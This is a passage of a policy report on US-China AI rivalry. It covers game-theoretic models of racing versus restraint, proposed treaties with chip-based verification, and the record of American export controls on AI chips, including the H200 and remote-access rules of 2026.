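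This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner but a weak one to people who expect AI to bring a useful, gradual advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Governments may also believe in superintelligence enough to spend billions on it but not enough to risk a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

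Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma". They illustrate it with made-up scores, where a higher number is better for the state making the choice.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is better if the other state holds back (10 against 2), and racing is better if the other state races (1 against 0). Two states that trust each other to hold back therefore have no reason to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

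How much trust a state needs depends on the scores. With the scores in the table, it should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If the reward for joint restraint were 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. The table can therefore show what kind of problem the two countries might have, but not how hard it would be to solve.

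Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when each kind of problem arises. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, and how sure the two states are that superintelligence is possible. Both states pause without needing an agreement if they fear catastrophe enough, and race if they fear defeat more. The temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. Between these cases, they may face the trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it, which is the outcome American advocates of racing worry about.

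What matters is how severe leaders *think* a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of AI is growing, and cite, among other evidence, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a poll of Americans is weak evidence of what Xi Jinping fears.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of attack that makes a lead dangerous might also deter states from seeking one. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang developed this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and compared it to nuclear deterrence. Each state would warn the other that it was prepared to disable any AI project close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. This resembles Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario.

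The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, while a state that relied on sabotage would have to act beforehand, on its best guess about how far a rival's research had got. It would need good intelligence, a reliable means of disruption and some shared understanding with its rival of which research would provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power striking another's data centres over research that looked harmless. The threat would be most believable if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, but by then it might be too late.

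The threat of sabotage also weakens the case for racing. If the threat works, nobody can win the race, and if it doesn't, a state that comes close to winning may still provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because defeat seemed worse.

### A model of speed, safety and hidden progress

All these arguments depend on how large the danger is and how much each side can see of the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) relates the two precisely, using a model of two competing companies. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. They say only in a footnote that they think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

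At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that safety research and public institutions can keep up with, and it rises at a steady rate *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a hazard, a continuing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

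A company's profits grow at rate *a* with its own capability and fall at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. If two companies start exactly at the threshold, they can either "pace", advancing together at speed *g* with no risk, or both race.

Suppose each company's profit starts at 1 and it discounts future profits at rate *r*. When the companies pace, profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) and are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) in total. When they race, profits grow faster, at *a* − *b*, but each company faces a constant hazard *h* of not surviving, which acts like an extra discount. Racing is therefore worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

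With *g* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25, that cutoff is 0.10. If the rates are yearly, this is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

| Hazard | Value to each company if both pace | Value to each company if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The table shows which course the companies would pick if they could choose together. Whether they would stick to it is another matter, because each also has to consider what it could gain by acting alone. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither company can improve on by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, which with these numbers are as follows:

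- **Hazard below 0.10:** racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint restraint from a tie at the threshold is not.
- **Hazard from 0.10 to 0.15:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Hazard above 0.15:** pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

The lower boundary equals the cutoff for joint payoffs. The hazard depends only on the company in front, so a company that races alone from a tie faces the same hazard as if both raced. It also earns at least as much, because its rival is behind. So if joint racing is worth more than pacing, either company can get at least that much by breaking away.

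The upper boundary, (1 − *g*)*a*, is the point at which a company would slow down even against a rival that never does. Below it, a leader that slows down is safer for a short time but loses its advantage, and the danger returns as its rival races on. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, racing on is worth slightly more to the leader (0.3448) than slowing down in this way (0.3396), so the race continues.

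Between the boundaries, the companies face something like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. At a hazard of 0.15, which is the upper boundary, both equilibria still exist. Each company would get 6.7 from pacing and 5 from racing, but they could still end up racing because each expected the other to.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.04 and 0.06. Companies can then grow quickly without leaving the safe zone, so they gain less by leaving it. In this model, safety work also weakens the reason to race, whereas advocates of racing tend to treat it as something that uses up a lead.

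Secrecy makes an agreement to pace harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company develops a new capability and when it releases it, which is when its rival can first see it. The companies can agree to pace on the understanding that either will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. But a company that cheats builds up a lead equal to the delay multiplied by (1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and it keeps the benefit afterwards.

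In the middle region, restraint can hold only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of a little over three years when the hazard is 0.12, but only about eight months when it is 0.105. Outside that region the length of the delay doesn't matter, because restraint always fails below the lower boundary and can always hold at or above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their unreleased models. Governments would find that harder to accept for military systems, which they may never reveal.

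States also differ from the companies in the model because military strength is mostly relative. The companies both become richer when they advance together, because *a* is larger than *b*, but an advance by one state may harm the other nearly as much as it benefits the first. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.29, both states would do better by pacing at any hazard above 0.005, yet racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.15.

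## Full cooperation: what would be agreed and how it would be checked

In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if each side would soon notice the other cheating. Full cooperation would make restraint a treaty obligation, checked by inspectors. The two governments would have to agree on what neither may build, who checks, and what happens to a state that cheats. No such treaty exists, only proposals, and the most detailed one is written as a story.

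### Four designs

| Design | What it limits | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | The computation that may go into one model | The two states inspect each other, or a joint body does | The other state drops the cap |
| Joint pause on superintelligence | Training above a set level, and research leading towards superintelligence | An international agency with constant access to data centres | The other state restarts with all the chips it has kept |
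| Shared laboratory | Frontier work anywhere outside the laboratory | Members' own scientists inside it, inspectors outside | The cheat loses its place and its share of the results |
| International agency | Whatever its members agree to limit | The agency's staff | The agency reports the breach, and members choose a penalty |

The last column gives the simplest response in each case, and governments could add others. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) connects checking with enforcement by noting that chips are physical goods, which governments can withhold from a state that breaks the rules.

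A cap on compute is the easiest limit to write down. The computation in a training run equals the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of full speed, would reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

Governments would rather limit dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure these in a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses the amount of compute in pre-training, the first stage of training, as a proxy. Researchers keep finding ways to get a better model out of the same compute, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models every year, and the two states would have to keep lowering it.

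A pause on superintelligence would also cover research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes such a halt and predicts that governments will accept it only once concern about AI is widespread. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give an international agency continuous access to every declared cluster of chips.

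A shared laboratory would put the most dangerous work in one place, where scientists from both countries could follow it and neither country could use it to pull ahead. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. But a government could keep its best scientists on a secret project at home and send others to the laboratory, so the arrangement would need the same checks on chips as a cap does.

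An international agency could enforce any of these limits. Proposals usually copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs.

### The nuclear precedent

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. The closest precedent for full cooperation is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected. Every country would have handed nuclear technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous work. One of the reviewed studies, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became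 possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else.

An American offer to freeze AI at today's levels would have the same flaw as the Baruch Plan, because it would preserve the American lead.

AI also differs from the bomb in ways that make it harder to control. A warhead has one use, but hospitals, banks and armies can all use the same chips. Companies build the best AI, unlike the first bombs, which governments built. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas by 1946 Hiroshima had made the bomb's danger clear.

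The comparison works best for chips, which, like enriched uranium, come from a few large plants. It is imperfect even there, because a chip becomes more dangerous as software improves, while a kilogram of uranium stays as dangerous as it was.

### Plan A

The most complete design for a joint regime is "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the project. Plan A is a year-by-year story that the project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the story has the United States make only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

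In the story, the two governments take joint control of new chips in the late 2020s and trace the existing ones. They move nearly all of the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors inspect the other's machines. Each government regulates its own companies, with no global regulator. The companies continue to train and sell models below a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

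The penalty for a breach is the most original part of the plan. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the computing power that each side had added since signing would be destroyed. One method is to give each side a kill switch for the other's new computing power. Another is to build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without bloodshed and without attacking a nuclear power's territory. However, a government planning a war could use its kill switch as a weapon and allege a breach afterwards.

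The AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A state could train a secret military AI on the rest, but according to Alexander, the project calculates that this would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. In one branch of the story, the secret program has the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project gives such a program less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth trying.

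One reader replied that a secret project could benefit China even if it never won, because the agreement would meanwhile slow the United States. The objection has some force, since a ceiling restrains the leader first and would slow American companies more than Chinese ones until China caught up.

Algorithms are a bigger problem, because tracing large data centres would no longer help if somebody found a way to train superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Plan A is meant to slow this kind of progress by getting most of its growth from extra chips, but it leaves researchers free to publish. A critic of the launch note wanted legal limits on spreading new methods. The AI Futures Project answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant added that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient method, either could secretly use it.

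In Alexander's account, China would sign partly because it is losing and would gain from an enforced tie. This avoids the flaw in the Baruch Plan but gives an American president less reason to agree. Alexander resolves this by making the president in his story wise.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is already a signed treaty, though a far less ambitious one. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The number of signatories has since risen from 29 to 38. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify and that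 the Foreign Ministry was still working to get the organization running. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru (2026).

RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Foreign Ministry stresses practical help for developing countries. None of this would cap training runs or provide for inspections of data centres. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories, so the United States was absent from the start. The organization might one day spread common safety standards, but its purpose is to share AI, and full cooperation would also require the United States and China to limit it.

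### How inspectors would check

Under any of the four designs, inspectors would mostly look for chips. The UN's reasons are that frontier AI requires compute, large amounts of compute are easy to see, and governments can count it and withhold it. Data and algorithms are much easier to hide.

Counting chips would begin at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes registering plants in key parts of the chip supply chain with a central verifier, who could then trace each chip to its buyer. Inspectors would also test some finished chips for secret alterations. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest examining one chip in every thousand at random. This would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored chips and, by the same formula, a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000.

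Counting chips at the factory misses every chip sold before the count began. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 large AI systems and estimated that they made up only 10–20% of the world total. Plan A's figure of 98.5% therefore depends on the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to falsify its own chipmaker's records. American export licensing tracks some sales, but there is no international registry.

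Physical inspection of data centres could start immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors would count the chips, check them against the registry and install cameras to make sure nobody removed, added or altered any. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors compare a building with its design to look for hidden rooms. It also suggests searching the records of firms that supply data centres with other specialised parts. These methods would find hidden chips but wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

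Inspectors could also look for heavy electricity use. The largest AI systems use as much power as a medium-sized city, and infrared satellites can detect the heat. Inside a declared site, meters on power, heat and network traffic would show when the chips were busy and how much they were communicating. This equipment exists, but nobody uses it to enforce an AI treaty. It would probably miss a small site inside a factory that already used a lot of power. If developers learned to train strong models across thousands of scattered consumer devices, most checks on AI chips would fail too.

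Chips could also report their own activity. In Aarne and Petrie's design, a small extra processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof casing and produces signed statements about what the chip has done. A stricter version blocks forbidden work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny "security blocks" through the chip, each of which checks for a valid licence. Each block generates a random number that the licence must match, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

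Such chips could reveal an oversized training run in a building that no inspector had entered. They would not help detect runs on older chips, or on new ones whose protection somebody had broken. The protection on current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a government, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare monitoring equipment good enough for Plan A. The American think tank IFP has recommended building test sites and one fully verifiable data centre, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

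Aarne and Petrie would have all the main powers sign each update to the rules that chips enforce. An update might last three months before the chip locked itself. To stop one power from disabling everybody's chips by refusing to sign, they suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. But if only the United States and China sign, a majority means both of them, so either could still block an extension. If one signature were enough, either state could secretly keep some of its own chips on the old rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

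For a declared training run, the operator would report what the chips had done and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and compare the results with the operator's. If the operator had falsified 1% of the stretches, repeating 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch. The draft treaty in *Article VII* would have the agency repeat the stretches at its own facility, which does not exist. The method cannot detect an undeclared run, and it requires the operator to hand over code and data it would much rather keep secret.

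People might reveal what the instruments missed. Inspectors could interview staff, and police could pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also expects whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were afraid of AI. This is plausible for an American company but much less so for a classified military project in either country, where an employee who talked to foreign inspectors could expect a long prison sentence or worse. Intelligence agencies in both countries already look for secret projects, but they can't count on finding them.

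### The inspection problem

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals seldom limit their weapons even when both would save money. An agreement needs inspections that reveal enough to prove each side is complying but too little to help its rival attack, and often no level of inspection does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to reassure the country's enemies would also have made it easier to attack.

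A military data centre might use 20,000 chips to analyse satellite images and propose targets. At the speeds used above, it could break a cap of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks, so the other state could not ignore it. Satellite pictures would show that the centre existed and roughly how much power it used, but not whether it was training a forbidden model. Inspectors inside could count the chips, but they would also see the power lines, cooling system and entrances, which would help someone plan a missile strike or sabotage. Meters would show when the chips were busy, and a sudden rise in use might reveal a military operation. Inspectors could be sure what the chips were doing only by repeating the centre's work, which would require the army to hand over its targeting software.

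The treaty could exempt small military sites. A site with 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to reach the cap, and one with 100 chips would need nearly eight years. But 100 chips are far too few for a modern army's AI, and a large exemption would encourage each army to do what the treaty forbids companies to do.

Self-reporting chips would work better, because they could confirm that no run had exceeded the cap and reveal nothing else. But each army would have to allow a device that its enemy had helped design into its most secret computers. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their results differ. That would stop either side from falsifying a report, but it might let one side shut down the other's chips in a crisis by making its own processor give a different result.

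AI inside weapons is even harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to check several kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. A drone needs only a small chip, and its owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. A treaty on large civilian data centres is therefore much more plausible than one on military AI as a whole.

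### When cheating pays

No inspection system would catch everything, so the important question is whether it would catch enough to make cheating unattractive. Aarne and Petrie modelled this for two states with an agreement based on self-reporting chips. Each state can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and once the other notices, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The result depends on three quantities:

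- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both states.
- **P(W | D)** is the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win. It is close to 0.5 if the rival notices quickly, and higher if the rival notices late.

The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

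The left side is a cheat's expected gain. In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If fast detection leaves the cheat with a 60% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, which is less than 1, so the agreement holds. If slow detection raises that chance to 85%, above the break-even point of 74%, cheating is worth 1.15 and the agreement fails.

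The result is very sensitive to how much the states want to win.

| Value of winning | Value of cheating, fast detection | Value of cheating, slow detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 2.30 |

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would put it near 1, while a state that values each extra piece of territory or wealth as much as the last would put it between 2 and 10. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the value of winning is above about 2.2, even instant detection is not enough to sustain an agreement, so better inspection can't save one between leaders who want to dominate and think the danger is small.

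Fear of catastrophe works in the other direction. If winning is worth 1.5, cheating never pays once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one in three, however slow the detection. The general cutoff is 1 − 1/U(W). (Aarne and Petrie print 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from their own condition.)

The model makes agreements look somewhat too stable because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman's calculation also does. If losing is worth 0.2 instead of 0, the break-even chance in the first example falls from 74% to 70%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem and doubt that it changes their main conclusions, which seems right given how small the change is.

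The same calculation applies to signing. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, and would not sign. It would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the trailing state offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than the race. The United States would be in this position if its leaders believed their lead of six to nine months would probably be decisive.

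If chips only reported violations, the other state could respond quickly to cheating, but both states would own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown of the agreement could start a sudden and dangerous race. Chips that blocked forbidden work would make cheating harder, but a state that found a way around the block would have a better chance of winning, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

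### Safety research that rivals could share

The two countries could work together on some of these tools before agreeing to any limits. Their researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The paper identifies four risks of joint safety research: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the country sharing its knowledge, expose secrets, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

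As RAND pointed out, safety techniques such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers can also make AI more capable. Testing whether a model could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon involves facts that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation. A better tamper-proof seal for a chip does not make the model running on it more capable, and the seal is useful only if both states trust it. American and Soviet scientists did similar work during the Cold War in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control negotiations.

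The main objection to joint design is that each side would learn how to defeat the security hardware. Simple ideas are safer to share than complicated ones. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Security hardware for AI chips is similarly complex. Aarne and Petrie argue that joint design would nevertheless make a backdoor harder to hide, since each side would have to justify every choice to the other. They may be right about a new, open design. But an American company would risk more by explaining the security of its existing chips, because Chinese engineers could then study them for weaknesses even if no treaty followed.

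## Selective export controls: how they work and what they have achieved

Unlike the treaties proposed for full cooperation, American export controls on AI chips have a record to judge, which goes back to October 2022.

Selective export controls block some sales and allow similar ones. American rules distinguish between sales by how powerful the chip is, where the buyer has its headquarters, how the buyer plans to use the chip and, since January 2026, how many chips the seller has already shipped. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict licensing for a few technologies with military value and ordinary trade in the rest.

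It is hard to keep the "yard" of restricted technology small. A chip slightly below the limit is almost as good as one slightly above it, and a company that can't buy chips can rent them, so officials keep finding gaps and writing rules to close them. A year after the first rules, Mondaq published a legal commentary titled *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

### The rules up to 2025

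The October 2022 rules covered the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Whether a chip was covered depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, a chip's computing speed relative to its area. According to Mondaq, BIS also extended the licensing rules to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and to 43 countries, to stop traders from passing chips through those countries to China.

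The next controls covered high-bandwidth memory, which designers place right beside the processor because an AI chip wastes much of its speed if data reach it slowly. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the December 2024 rule that restricted this memory, along with more chipmaking tools and their software.

BIS has tightened the tool rules since then and imposed large fines for breaking them. In August 2025 it ended an exemption that had let a few foreign companies equip their factories in China without licences. It said it would grant licences for what those factories needed to keep running, but not for expansion or upgrades. In February 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending about $126 million of equipment to a blacklisted Chinese customer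 through South Korea.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which greatly expanded export controls. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, gave 18 close allies easier terms, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The government can still control models in other ways. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required an American developer to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.

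Trump's policy on finished chips changed more than once. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. In 2025 Trump blocked its sale to China and then allowed it, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Around August, Beijing effectively stopped the sales.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell it to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for certain chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. To qualify, a chip must also have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate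 at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

TPP measures a chip's speed while allowing for precision. A chip can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so BIS multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers in bits:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

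The H200 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2023) lists exactly twice as many 8-bit operations, 3,958 trillion per second. According to a footnote, this figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. TPP doesn't count the shortcut. If it did, the H200 would have a TPP of 31,664 and fail the test, but the rule names it as a chip that passes.

The newer B300 exceeds both limits. NVIDIA's specifications list a server with eight B300s at 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 13,500 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of 54,000. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 8,000 gigabytes per second.

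Passing the two limits only gets an application considered. The exporter must also certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips because of the sale;
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will stay within 50% of what American customers have received;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment;
- no military, military-intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or rent time on them.

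BIS applies the 50% cap to each product separately. It measures volume by combined total processing performance (TPP), counting from the day the product first went on sale in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap grows only as American customers buy more H200s, and they are moving to newer chips.

The rule applies to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China. This route also allows Washington to collect a 25% charge on them.

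Chinese buyers that rent out computing power face extra conditions. They must screen their customers, and they may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, the restriction on weights would stop a company like Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model trained on H200s. It would be very hard to enforce, because a finished model gives little sign of which chips its developer used.

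Most of the other conditions have the same weakness. The laboratory can confirm what a chip is before it leaves, but the only evidence of how it is used afterwards is the buyer's paperwork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale, but provide no way to do this.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

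Chinese companies could use advanced American AI chips without importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that served customers in China over the internet.

The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres outside the United States. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

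| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Open to case-by-case review for China | Chips needed to pass the 12,000,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Below 6,500 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | No | 223 |

Suppose a data centre in Japan owns 5,000 H200s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. That comes to about 11.1 million TPP, so the new control does not apply. If the centre rents out another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and it needs a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites makes no difference if the sites share work over a network.

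The trigger is low, since the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence. At full power, 758 H200s draw about half a megawatt, whereas BIS had advised exporters in 2025 to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Running at 40% of full speed, the chips would need a little over six months to reach the treaty cap of 10²⁵ operations discussed earlier. A trigger this low can therefore affect companies that are nowhere near training a frontier model, though BIS may still grant them licences.

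Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those on shopping sites.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports each month. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

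Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some may go to court instead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. Yet BIS now holds that, since 2023, its rules have covered data centres that devote more than half their computing power to a Chinese customer.

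The new rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company could rent thousands of chips in Texas without triggering the rule, because the chips are never exported.

### How much compute China has

The effect of the controls is easiest to see in how much computing power Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share was falling. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more than that. To compare different chips, researchers convert them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same speed.

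This figure leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling would raise China's share to 8% or 9%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two other estimates. One writer counted legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who hadn't seen that figure estimated how much computing Chinese AI services would need, and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork.

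Export controls are only one reason for the gap, as American companies also spend far more. But Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than they could get. By January 2026 they had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to TradingPedia, for a total of some $54 billion. Those chips would have nearly doubled the country's compute. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the real demand was probably lower, though still large.

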